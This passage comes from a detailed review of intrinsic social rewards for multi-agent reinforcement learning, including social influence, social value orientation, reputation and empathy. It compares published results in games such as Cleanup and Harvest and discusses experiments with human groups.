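Mutual information measures how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about the other's. It is 0.37 nats in the first example and 0.15 in the second. With two actions each, its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which it reaches when k takes each action half the time and each one always leads to a different action by j. Jaques and colleagues reward the effect of the particular action rather than the average effect, because this makes it easier for an agent to learn which of its actions had an effect.

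The influence reward extends empowerment, an existing reward for single agents, to control over other agents. Empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state of its surroundings, so it is high when the agent has a lot of control over what happens next. Jaques and colleagues expected the influence reward to improve coordination, since agents have to respond to each other in tasks such as handling an object together. They also argued that it would make learning less noisy, because the others' behaviour varies less once an agent takes its own actions into account.

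### Influence through actions, messages and predictions

The experiments used groups of five agents that learned with A3C, as Hughes and colleagues had. In the first experiment, only some agents received the influence reward. These influencers acted first at every step so that the others could respond, and the training program read the others' action probabilities directly from their policy networks. Agents in a comparison group could see one another's actions but received no influence reward. Seeing actions helped, but the influence reward eventually led to a significantly higher collective return in both games. The best number of influencers was one in Cleanup and three in Harvest.

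The single influencer in Cleanup came to signal where the apples were. The other agents wandered while they waited for apples to grow, but the influencer stood still unless it was going for an apple. When it set off, an agent that could not see the apple could infer that there was one. An agent at the river could infer that its cleaning had not yet produced any apples if the influencer did not head for the orchard. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance, which bees use to tell one another where food is. The formula helps explain why the influencer stood still, since constant movement would have carried no information and earned no influence reward.

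The second experiment added a message channel. At each step, every agent sent one symbol from a small set, and the others received it one step later. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*, because sending them carries no penalty and the symbols have no preset meaning. Earlier studies had found that selfish agents do not learn to use them effectively. Each agent had separate policies for acting and for sending symbols. The action policy learned only from extrinsic reward, while the message policy could also learn from the symbols' influence on what others did next. In the setting that worked best for Cleanup, the message policy learned from influence alone.

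In comparison groups without the influence reward, the symbols had almost no effect on what listeners did. With the reward, agents matched symbols to their own actions more consistently, and listeners occasionally responded to them. An agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10% of steps.

In the third experiment, agents no longer needed access to each other's policies. Each agent trained an extra part of its network to predict what the others would do next, based on their previous actions and its own view of the map. It used these predictions to estimate how the others would have responded if it had acted differently. Because predictions are less reliable for agents that are out of sight, an agent was rewarded only for influencing those it could see. This may also have encouraged it to stay near them. Agents that learned to predict others but got no influence reward did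 better than plain selfish learners, and agents that also got the reward did best.

Jaques and colleagues report these final collective returns:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish baseline | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of others | 392 | 588 |

All six influence scores are above the selfish baseline, but each version of the influence reward beats inequity aversion in only one of the two games. The inequity-aversion scores also come from Hughes and colleagues' paper, not from new runs under the same conditions. The table therefore supports the modest claim that agents can do roughly as well as inequity-averse ones without seeing one another's rewards, though which version does so depends on the game.

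### Effect without benefit

By the definitions used so far, the influence reward is not altruistic in the motivational sense, because it does not include others' payoffs. One of the paper's tests can make it look altruistic. In a small game, one agent starts trapped in a box, and a second agent can open the box or eat apples, which never run out. After training, selfish agents opened the box in 0% of runs. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps, and their influence reward jumped when the box opened.

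The reward measures how much an agent changes another's behaviour, and letting a trapped agent out changes its behaviour greatly because it can do very little while trapped. The free agent also loses almost nothing by the rescue, since the apples never run out. Shutting a free agent in would also change its behaviour greatly and might have earned a similar reward, but the game offered no way to do it. Soares's point that training can produce kind behaviour without kind values applies here, because the influence reward for opening the box would be just as large if the other agent were better off inside.

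Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others uncooperatively, and that the results may depend on the task and on the weight of the influence reward. In Cleanup and Harvest, for example, an agent could have a great deal of influence through the fining beam if the others ran away whenever it turned towards them. In the worked example, the reward would still be 0.37 if "north" meant "away from the apples".

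They argue that the message channel does not have this problem. A listener can ignore messages, and because its acting policy learns only from extrinsic reward, it will learn to respond only if messages help it earn more of that reward. A speaker can therefore gain influence only by being useful. They compared 100 combinations of settings and random seeds and found that agents who were more open to influence also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument, but groups that had learned better in general might both respond more to messages and eat more apples.

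The argument depends on repeated meetings, as Jaques and colleagues acknowledge. A speaker that misleads its listeners eventually loses influence over them, but in a single encounter it would face no such penalty. Helping the listener can also harm the group. In Harvest, a message that leads a listener to the last apple in a patch earns the listener a point but destroys the patch for everyone. Honest communication can therefore help agents exhaust the apples faster by making them better informed.

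Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, object to the measure itself. KL divergence shows how much another agent's behaviour changes but not in what way, so they consider it of limited use for encouraging cooperation. They keep the counterfactual comparison but apply it to the other agent's expected return, Qⱼ:

value influence of k on j = Qⱼ(given k's action) − Qⱼ(averaged over k's possible actions)

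The value influence of agent k's action on agent j is positive when the action helps j and negative when it harms j. Agents called Reciprocators keep a running balance of how much another agent has helped them, minus how much they have helped it. A Reciprocator's intrinsic reward is this balance multiplied by the value influence of its current action. If k is a Reciprocator whose balance with j is 2, an action that raises j's expected return by 0.5 gives k a bonus of 1. If the balance is −2, the same action reduces k's reward by 1, and harming j gives k a bonus. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game, Reciprocators could lead purely selfish learners towards behaviour that benefited both sides. A Reciprocator returns both favours and injuries, so it has no general concern for others, but its reward does distinguish between helping and harming them.

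### When agents are rewarded for the group's apples

Jaques and colleagues also trained agents whose reward did include the others' payoffs, as a control. Each agent learned from

rₖ + η · Σⱼ rⱼ

where rₖ is its own extrinsic reward and the sum covers the other four agents. They tried values of η from 0 to 2 and found that 0.85 worked best in both games. These agents achieved a higher collective return, as expected, but divided it very unequally. Among all the settings tried in Cleanup, no group with a collective return above 20 had all five agents earning more than zero.

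The formula makes this outcome unsurprising. If an agent cleans for a whole episode and the others eat 100 apples as a result, it receives a reward of 85 without eating anything. It therefore has little reason to go to the orchard, and the others have little reason to take its place at the river. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split among four agents trained on the group's total reward in a smaller version of Cleanup. Two agents collected all the apples, and equality was about 0.5.

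The agents whose reward included others' gains produced groups in which some members got nothing. The influence agents, whose reward ignored others' gains, still beat the selfish baselines when Jaques and colleagues multiplied collective return by equality. An agent's reward is therefore a poor guide to how its group will share the apples.

### Tuning, discarded runs and later tests

The scores in the original paper come from the best settings found in a random search, each tested with five random seeds. The researchers used the same size of search for the settings that all the agents shared, but the influence agents had additional settings to tune, including the weight of the influence reward, the number of influencers and the time over which the weight increased. The best weight ranged from 0.146 for basic influence in Cleanup to 4.825 for messages in Harvest. Both basic-influence scores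 in the table come from measures of influence other than the KL divergence, although the researchers found that the choice of measure made little difference. The influence agents also outperformed the baselines when the comparison covered the five best settings for each type of agent.

Like Hughes and colleagues before them, Jaques and colleagues discarded every Harvest run in which one agent failed to learn to collect apples. An idle agent leaves more apples to grow back, so these groups reach a very high return even if the others don't hold back. Discarding the runs is defensible because it removes high scores that don't come from cooperation. But the remaining results cover only runs in which every agent learned to collect apples, so they don't show what a designer could expect from training a new group.

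Changing the learning algorithm made a larger difference. In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) combined empowerment with curiosity and tested agents with and without intrinsic rewards in both games. With PPO, Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that the intrinsic rewards significantly changed the results, and PPO did not succeed in Harvest at all. But Heemskerk did not tune the settings. Since the best influence weight varied so much in the original experiments, an untuned test could easily miss a real effect.

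Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran both social rewards as comparisons for a method of their own, again without tuning:

| Game and algorithm | Selfish baseline | Inequity aversion | Social influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, PPO, five agents | 484 | 432 | 554 |
| Harvest, A3C, four agents | 622 | 495 | 476 |

In Cleanup, the influence agents earned 14% more than the selfish ones, whereas in the original experiments they earned about two to four times as much. In Harvest, they earned 24% less. When Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi used PPO in Harvest, all the methods performed almost identically. *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi, Hassanjani and Ramazi, 2023), from the same team, reports a similar advantage in Cleanup, where the influence agents earned 525 and the selfish ones 471. Its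 Harvest figures for these three methods are the same as in the first paper, so they add no new evidence.

The selfish PPO agents in Cleanup scored more than five times as much as the selfish A3C agents of Jaques and colleagues, and more than that study's best influence agents. The versions of the game differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the influence reward looked so effective in 2019 partly because the selfish agents were learning badly, and that a better algorithm can provide much of the same benefit.

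Two other teams found that the influence reward had little effect in Cleanup. Kong and colleagues tested it with five random seeds and report that it hardly improved the collective return in Cleanup or in a coin-collecting game. Their version of Cleanup was harder, because agents had no cleaning beam and had to walk to each piece of waste. Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, tuned each method's settings separately and gave all five agents the influence reward. In Cleanup, these agents did only marginally better than selfish PPO agents and clearly worse than agents that took one another's rewards into account. In Harvest, most methods differed little. Training lasted at most a million steps, whereas Jaques and colleagues spent at least 20 million steps just increasing the weight of the influence reward in their first experiment.

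Xiang and colleagues also gave some agents a curiosity reward for reaching situations they had failed to predict. This reward makes no reference to other agents, yet it worked about as well as the influence reward in Cleanup. This may be because both rewards help mainly by getting agents to try more things, so that some of them discover what cleaning does. The original experiments cannot rule this out because, although all their agents, including the selfish ones, had a standard bonus for varying their actions, no comparison group had a curiosity reward.

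*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a reward for exploration by several agents at once, drawing on research into both curiosity and influence. This problem had been studied much less than exploration by a single agent.

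## Social value orientation: a target share for others

The influence reward does not depend on whether others gain or lose. A more direct way to make an agent prosocial is to count others' payoffs towards its own reward, most simply as a weighted sum. Psychologists study the same trade-off in people as *social value orientation* (SVO), a person's preferred division of resources between themselves and others. DeepMind researchers turned SVO into a reward by giving each agent a target share for others. Under this reward, an increase in others' payoffs doesn't always increase the agent's own reward, which affects how well the method works.

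### A weighted sum of two payoffs

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied pairs of agents in which agent i learns from

(1 − α) · Rᵢ + α · Rⱼ

where Rᵢ is its own payoff and Rⱼ its partner's. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 counts both payoffs equally, and one with α = 1 ignores its own.

Their main test was the Stag Hunt, where cooperating gives the highest payoff if both players do it but is risky because the other player may not. In this version, two hunters get 2 points each, a forager gets 1 point whatever the other does, and a lone hunter gets a lower payoff g. If g is −2, a selfish agent should hunt only if it estimates at least a 0.75 probability that its partner will hunt. For an agent with α = 0.5, the partner's loss from hunting alone also counts, so the threshold drops to 0.375.

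Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either agent's α widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. If one agent's α is high enough, joint hunting becomes the only stable outcome. A designer who cares about a single agent's payoff may therefore do best to make that agent prosocial. In experiments with two players, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. With five players, a single prosocial agent had a large effect if it was at the centre of a star-shaped network, but little effect if every agent played with every other. Making one agent prosocial also failed in a grid world where a stag chased the nearest agent. Agents exploring at random rarely reached the stag together, so even a prosocial agent learned to avoid it.

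The Stag Hunt is an easy case because no player gains by abandoning joint hunting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, any α above 0.25 makes cooperating the better choice whatever the partner does. But against a selfish partner, such an agent gets 0 points while the partner gets 4. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn of this exploitation and of values of α near 1. An agent with α = 0.9 would give up almost 9 points for its partner to gain 1. An agent with α at or below 0.5 accepts a loss only if their combined score rises.

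In larger groups, the best weight depends on the game. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues varied how much a co-player's apple was worth to an agent relative to one of its own. In Cleanup, the return was 1,260 at a ratio of 0.25, 1,780 at 0.5, 1,310 at 0.75 and 970 at 1, where all apples counted equally. The exact peak is uncertain, since the standard deviations at 0.5 and 0.75 were 340 and 410. Guo and colleagues suggest that some self-interest helps because a common reward hides whose action earned it. In Harvest without internal walls, the return kept rising with the ratio, probably because even one defector does so much damage there.

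### The reward angle

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, describe how an agent is doing relative to its group by a *reward angle*:

θ = arctan(r̄₋ᵢ / rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward and r̄₋ᵢ the average reward of the others. The angle is 0° if only the agent itself earns anything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if only the others earn. Each agent also has a target angle, its SVO, and learns from

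rᵢ − w · |θ_SVO − θ|

where w sets the strength of the penalty for missing the target. The rewards inside the angle are smoothed traces of the kind that Hughes and colleagues used.

For example, if an agent gets a reward of 1 while the others in its group average 3, its reward angle is arctan 3, or 71.6°. If its target is 45°, the gap is 26.6°, or 0.46 radians, and with w = 0.2 the agent loses about 0.09 points on that step.

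If the others' average rises to 5 while the agent still has 1, the penalty increases to 0.12, even though nobody is worse off. The weighted sum would have increased the agent's reward. The angle and the penalty stay the same if everyone's reward is multiplied by the same factor, for example from one apple each to a hundred each. An agent with a target of 45° therefore behaves much like an inequity-averse one.

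Demir and colleagues found that this had a harmful effect in their version of Harvest, where half the agents earned three times as much per apple as the rest. With a target of 45°, both types fired the time-out beam equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of play. Low earners singled them out because removing a high earner from play narrowed the gap. Rescaling each agent's trace to its own range removed this difference.

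Demir and colleagues also point out that the angle is ambiguous when rewards are negative. If an agent has 1 point and the others average −3, the ratio is −3 and the angle is −71.6°. If the agent has −1 and the others average 3, the angle is the same, although the first agent looks selfish and the second altruistic. Fines in Cleanup and Harvest can easily produce such values, especially early in training, when agents fire at random.

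### Uniform and mixed populations

Earlier studies had usually given every agent in a group the same social reward. McKee and colleagues tested whether a population with varied preferences would do better. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode, so an agent could not count on the same partners. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches.

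For each game they trained 12 uniform populations, four with every target at 0°, four at 45° and four at 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, drawing the targets from normal distributions with five means, from 15° to 75°, and four standard deviations, from 5.6° to 11.3°. Each combination of mean and standard deviation had four random seeds. The table gives average collective returns, with standard deviations in brackets, and equality.

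| Target angles | HarvestPatch return | Equality | Cleanup return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (102) | 0.90 | −10 (12) | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 (52) | 0.97 | 1 (2) | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 (248) | 0.29 | 564 (235) | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553 (575) | 0.90 | 0 (6) | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 (107) | 0.94 | 2 (2) | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 (236) | 0.95 | 6 (7) | 0.38 |
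| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 (122) | 0.91 | 319 (335) | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 (233) | 0.76 | 1,939 (561) | 0.87 |

The totals appear to cover all 30 agents, judging by the median returns below, so they are not comparable with the five-agent totals in other studies. The Cleanup equality scores mean little in rows with a return near zero, because there was almost nothing to share.

In Cleanup, the mixed populations with a mean of 75° earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists and shared it more equally. In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists earned the highest total, but most of it went to a minority. McKee and colleagues therefore also compared the median agent's return. In HarvestPatch, it was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. Both differences were statistically significant.

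The researchers examined one successful mixed population in each game. Agents with higher targets cleaned more, and they more often set off for the river while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, they were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch, and they kept further away from other agents, which spread the harvesting over more patches. Overall, agents were somewhat more selfish than their targets implied.

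These results are weaker evidence for variety than they appear. The medians are for all the mixed populations and all the uniform ones, and a third of the uniform populations were purely selfish. The best mixed populations had a mean target of 75°, but McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population at 75°, so the mixed populations' success may come from the average rather than the mixture. Among the mixed populations in HarvestPatch, a wider spread of targets went with a slightly higher median when the mean target was high. In Cleanup, where mixing seemed to help most, the researchers found no significant effect of spread.

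### Why pure altruists split into givers and takers

An agent with a target of 90° prefers that others get rewards and it gets none. A whole group cannot satisfy this preference, because at least one agent has to eat the apples. With w = 0.2, if five such agents eat equally, each has an angle of 45° and loses 0.157 points per step, a total of 0.785. If one agent eats everything, it loses 0.314 and the other four lose nothing, so the total penalty is less than half as large.

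It is also hard to leave, because a giver that eats until it is level with the others begins to lose 0.157 points per step. The penalty doesn't shrink as the traces fade, since their ratio stays the same until someone eats again. After seven steps, the giver has lost more than the one point it got for eating an apple. A taker loses at most 0.314 points per step and makes up for this by eating often.

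McKee and colleagues relate the split to the *lazy-agent problem* in teams that share a reward. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that once one agent has learned something useful, a second may stop exploring and stay idle, because its attempts could disrupt the first agent's work. The altruists in Cleanup do the cleaning but neglect collecting apples, so "lazy" is a misleading name for them. In HarvestPatch, however, an altruist can help just by doing nothing. This may be why uniform altruists had such a high return there, since a few harvesters are less likely to strip the patches than many.

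An equality of 0.29 is roughly what would result if nine of the 30 agents shared all the apples equally and the rest got none. McKee and colleagues found that agents kept the same roles whoever else was in the group, so they had not learned to adapt how they cooperated to the group they were in. If nine agents were takers and the rest givers, about one random group in seven would consist entirely of givers, with nobody to eat what they provide or spare.

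Kelley and Thibaut, the psychologists whose theory McKee and colleagues drew on, had noticed a similar problem. In some two-player games, when one player tries to maximise their partner's outcome, the partner does better by pursuing their own interest than by being equally generous.

The same kind of split appeared among the agents described under "Social influence" that were rewarded for the group's apples, and in the two-agent Cleanup experiments of Wei and colleagues. When both agents learned from the average of their two rewards, one did all the cleaning in every run. The pair cleaned almost as much in total as agents with the combined preference for altruism and fairness, but got about 38% fewer apples per unit of cleaning.

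### How much altruism is enough

In Cleanup, a preference for equal shares (a target of 45°) was evidently not enough for agents to earn much. Populations with a mean target of 45° earned almost nothing, whether their targets were identical or mixed. Returns rose only when the mean target reached 60°, and even then their standard deviation was larger than their average.

The formula suggests why. An agent that cleans while others eat has a reward angle close to 90°. If its target is 45°, it loses about 0.08 points per step in Cleanup, where w was 0.1, so the social term penalizes it for doing work the group needs. With the same target, an equal share has no penalty, even if it is tiny. The penalty for getting nothing while others eat is smaller than the penalty for an equal share only if the target is above 67.5°, halfway between 45° and 90°. This comparison leaves out the reward from eating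 apples and what agents happen to discover during training, but it fits the sharp rise in returns at high angles.

SocialJax provides a check with a different learning algorithm, PPO. Guo and colleagues gave all seven agents the same target and measured these returns:

| Target angle | Cleanup | Harvest without internal walls |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.02 | 80 |
| 22.5° | 0.06 | 69 |
| 45° | 51 | 68 |
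| 67.5° | 1,060 | 238 |
| 90° | 1,411 | 255 |

Here too, the large increase came between 45° and 67.5°. In Harvest, agents with moderate targets were slightly less productive than selfish agents. The Cleanup results also show that a population can produce many apples without variety. But Guo and colleagues report no equality scores for these runs, so their altruists may also have split into givers and takers. Their published settings for these experiments also list only one random seed.

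In Harvest, the strongly altruistic agents, at 90°, left more apples on the map than agents under a common reward but earned less, 255 against 420. Guo and colleagues explain that altruistic agents may leave apples for others who are also leaving them, and in extreme cases nobody eats. In Cleanup, the altruists did better than agents under a common reward but worse than agents that valued a co-player's apple at half of their own.

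Both teams chose the weight w by testing agents with a target of 90° and then used the same value for every other angle. Agents at 45° might have done better with a weight tuned for them. The results are therefore better evidence that an equal-share target failed under these settings than that cooperation in Cleanup requires extreme altruism. The weighted sums in SocialJax also give reason to doubt that requirement, because a Cleanup group did well even when each agent valued a co-player's apple at a quarter of its own.

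### Mixed orientations in other games

A follow-up at DeepMind kept the name SVO but changed the formula. In Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, an agent with angle θ learns from

rᵢ · cos θ + r̄₋ᵢ · sin θ

This is a weighted sum again, so at any angle between 0° and 90° an agent always gains when others do. At 45° it values the others' average reward as much as its own. But in a group of five, an apple eaten by another agent raises that average by only a quarter, so the agent values it a quarter as much as an apple it eats itself. It values all apples equally only at about 76°. The same angle can therefore represent different preferences in the two versions of SVO and in groups of different sizes.

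The 2023 experiments used small grid worlds in which two agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When the agents meet, the mixes they carry determine their payoffs in a Stag Hunt, Chicken or Prisoner's Dilemma. In each game, four selfish agents trained together learned to carry similar mixes. Four agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° learned different mixes, with more "cooperate" tokens at higher angles. In a five-player game about eating mushrooms, agents with low or negative angles sometimes ate a kind of mushroom that gave them a small loss and destroyed food for everyone.

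Madhushani and colleagues then froze these agents and trained a new, selfish agent to do as well as possible against them. The new agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors in the Stag Hunt, but to defect against everyone in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents with high angles cooperated no matter how their partner behaved, so the new agent had no reason not to exploit them. It thus learned from a mixed population to respond to its partners only in games where responding was in its own interest. Its results with partners it had not trained with were just as uneven. "Prosocially rewarded agents among unfamiliar partners" covers tests of that kind.

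### Inferring altruism from behaviour

In all these experiments the designer knows each agent's angle. Someone who sees only the behaviour has a harder task, because a person who passes a colleague a plate may want to help or may simply like a tidy kitchen. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked when an observer can separate the two. They assume that each agent i in a group of n maximises

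rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) · Σⱼ rⱼ

where rᵢ is what the agent wants for itself and the sum covers the other agents. The altruism level λᵢ is 0 for a selfish agent, 1 for one that values the others' average as much as its own reward, and negative for one that wants to do harm. For angles below 90°, Madhushani and colleagues' formula is equivalent, with λ equal to tan θ. The angle penalty of McKee and colleagues has a different form, so the results below don't carry over to it.

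Suppose a chef acts as if passing a plate to Ana were worth 0.5, and Ana gains 1 from having it. The chef may enjoy passing plates (own reward 0.5, λ = 0) or may care about Ana (own reward 0, λ = 0.5). If the chef also works with Ben, who has no use for plates, passing him one is still worth 0.5 to the chef under the first explanation but worth nothing under the second.

Villin and Dimitrakakis proved a general version of this idea. If an observer sees each agent in two groups, and its partners behave differently enough between them, the observer can determine the agent's altruism level, λ, exactly and its own reward up to a constant. To explain the agent's behaviour with a wrong λ, the observer would have to adjust the agent's own reward differently for each group, but the agent has the same reward function in both.

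The proof assumes that agents have settled into a noisy form of equilibrium, know one another's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. For practical use, the researchers developed a statistical method that tolerates suboptimal behaviour. They tested it in random three-player games, measuring error on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing. With the same total number of recordings, the error in the altruism level was 0.024 when the recordings covered four groups and 0.352 when they covered one. Their second method depended less on the number of groups in these games, with errors of 0.040 for four groups and 0.059 for one, but it was less reliable with four players.

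They also simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked at a time. The program inferred each chef's rewards from recordings, and the researchers used the result to build an AI partner with an adjustable altruism level. When the recordings covered all three pairs, raising the level helped the AI's human-like partner almost as much as if the AI had known that chef's true rewards. With an existing method that had seen only one pair, raising the level did not help the chef and sometimes made the chef worse off, because the AI was giving more weight to rewards it had inferred incorrectly.

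## Reputation and self-referenced preferences: rewards that need no view of others' payoffs

Inequity aversion, SVO and the evolved rewards described under "Reward networks evolved by group return" all require each agent to know what every other agent has earned. A simulator can supply these numbers, but agents in the real world would seldom have them. Mohamed and colleagues point out that a reward is a private signal of how good an experience was. People cannot see how rewarding something is for someone else, and different manufacturers have no reason to make their self-driving cars report objectives to one another. Experiments in which agents read one another's rewards therefore don't show whether agents could learn to cooperate without that information.

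The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues does not use payoffs at all, so the agent does not need to see those of others. Two other designs still compare an agent with its group, but one uses the work that others do, which the agent could observe, and the other uses the agent's own estimate of how well they are doing.

### A penalty for doing less than the others

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, gave agents a concern for their reputation. A revised version followed four years later, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. In this model, an agent's reputation in Cleanup is the amount of waste it has recently cleaned, and its intrinsic reward is

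uᵢ = − α · max(c̄ − cᵢ, 0) − β · max(cᵢ − c̄, 0)

where cᵢ is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ the group's average. The formula has the same shape as inequity aversion but compares work instead of earnings. Recent cleaning is a fading total:

cᵢᵗ = 0.97 · cᵢᵗ⁻¹ + qᵢᵗ

with qᵢᵗ equal to 1 if the agent cleaned on that step and 0 otherwise. A spell of cleaning loses half its weight after about 23 steps, so an agent has to keep returning to the river to maintain its standing.

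Each agent got its own α, between 2.4 and 3.0, and its own β, between 0.16 and 0.20. Suppose the five agents' cleaning totals are 6, 4, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 2. With α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, each agent that has not cleaned loses 5.4 points on that step, while the agent with a total of 6 loses 0.72. The large penalty for falling behind comes from the theory of *competitive altruism*, according to which people try to appear more generous than their peers because generosity makes them attractive as partners. The small penalty for being ahead represents a dislike of being exploited by free riders.

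An agent therefore needs to observe five numbers, its own recent cleaning and that of the other four, but does not need to observe anyone's apples. The reward also relies on a designer to decide that cleaning is what counts. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that all agents know from the start that the group expects them to clean. The reward would make agents clean a river even if it had no effect on the orchard, so it can produce altruism only in the behavioural sense.

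### Human groups at the river

The researchers then had people play Cleanup, which nobody working on learning agents had done before. They recruited 120 participants at University College London, in 24 groups of five. Each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes, seven in each of two conditions, and half the groups started with each. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all the other players looked the same and participants saw only their own bar. Participants earned £15 plus half a penny per point.

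The game was a dilemma for people too. When all five players cleaned a substantial amount, they ate an average of 372 apples each. A lone free rider among four cleaners ate 466, but when nobody cleaned much, the average was 110.

For comparison, the researchers trained 120 agents under each condition, drawing five at random for every episode. They then stopped the training, sorted the agents into 24 groups and had each group play seven episodes.

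| Average per episode | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning, whole group | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Collective return | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Both people and agents cleaned more, earned more and took turns more when they were identifiable than when they were not, and they were less inclined to divide the river into separate territories. All these differences were statistically significant. The size of people's returns can't be compared with that of agents' returns, because the human episodes had twice as many steps and apples grew at a different rate.

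Each effect had the same direction in agents as in people but was larger in agents. Identifiability increased cleaning by 41% among agents and 18% among people, and the return by 78% among agents and 25% among people. Anonymous human groups still cleaned 85% as much as identifiable ones and earned 80% as many points, so Hughes and colleagues' claim that anonymity destroys cooperation is too strong for the human groups.

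The evidence that people took turns is also weaker than the evidence that agents did. The turn-taking score is based on how many turns others take at the river between a player's own turns. It is 0 if one player takes every turn and 1 if all five rotate strictly, but five equally active players going in random order would score about 0.59. The agents scored 0.75, well above that, while people scored 0.62, which is close to it. In a statistical analysis, turn-taking accounted for 47% of the increase in return among agents and 29% among people.

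Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover than territories. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, apples soon become scarcer unless another agent goes to clean, so the return is a reliable cue to take over. Agents that move at random early in training are very unlikely to keep to five separate stretches of river, so they never learn that dividing the river would work.

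### What anonymity takes away

The anonymous agents had the same intrinsic reward, with the same weights, as the identifiable ones, and only the information that went into it changed. The two versions of the paper report the same results but describe this change differently. McKee and colleagues say that an anonymous agent received the cleaning records only of agents within nine squares, while Hughes and colleagues say that a lot of noise was added to the records.

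The first description makes the drop in cooperation easy to explain. An agent in the orchard is mostly near other agents that are eating and haven't cleaned much lately. The average it sees is low, so it gets little or no penalty for staying. With noisy records, the penalty is a poor guide to whether the agent is doing its share. In either case, the agent still has a motive to keep up with the others, but this no longer leads it to the river because it cannot tell who cleaned. A designer could therefore find the prosocial term intact in the reward function and still be wrong about how the agent will behave.

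This result is almost built in for the agents, since the researchers removed the information that the reward depends on, but it is a real finding for people. Hughes and colleagues argue that it favours their model over inequity aversion, SVO and social influence. Those rewards do not depend on who is who, so anonymity should make no difference to agents that have them, though the researchers did not train such agents to test this. Their own formula does not strictly need identities either, because an agent could compute its penalty from its own record and the group average. The anonymous condition in the human experiment removed both the colours and the bars, so it is unclear which kind of information matters. Participants did report caring more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (an average of 4.0 on a seven-point scale) than when they were anonymous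 (1.8).

In the revised version, Hughes and colleagues also reinterpret the reward as a nudge that helps a population discover cleaning, rather than a taste for altruism, because trained agents get little intrinsic reward compared with what they earn from apples. Their statistical test shows only that intrinsic reward was lower than extrinsic reward, which is unsurprising because the intrinsic term can never be positive. The printed formula also suggests large penalties. If all five agents have equal records and one cleans for a step, the average rises by 0.2 and each of the others loses about 0.54 points on that step, while the identifiable agents earned only about 0.12 points per step. Unless the researchers rescaled the records without describing it, the penalty remained a strong incentive after training.

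### Imagining oneself in another's place

The reputation reward works only if a designer can say in advance what counts as a contribution. An agent can instead use its own experience to judge how others are faring. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, tried this with a simulated robot and a cat that shared a room and could harm each other. The robot imagined swapping places with the cat and rated the cat's position by what it had learned about its own safety. It then chose actions by a weighted average of this rating and the rating of its own position. The more weight the cat's position had, the less often the robot harmed the cat. The robot also took longer to learn to survive, because harming the cat would have removed the only danger in the room.

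Estimating another's state is not enough to make an agent help. In Yoshida and Man (2025), *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, one agent has food and chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it to a partner that cannot reach any. The agent rarely passed food when it could see its partner's hunger but only its own hunger affected its reward, and it passed food often once its partner's hunger also counted, at half the weight of its own. In a further experiment, the agent saw only an outward expression of its partner's hunger. It learned to infer its own hunger from its own expressions and applied the same inference to its partner, but again it helped only if the partner's hunger affected its reward.

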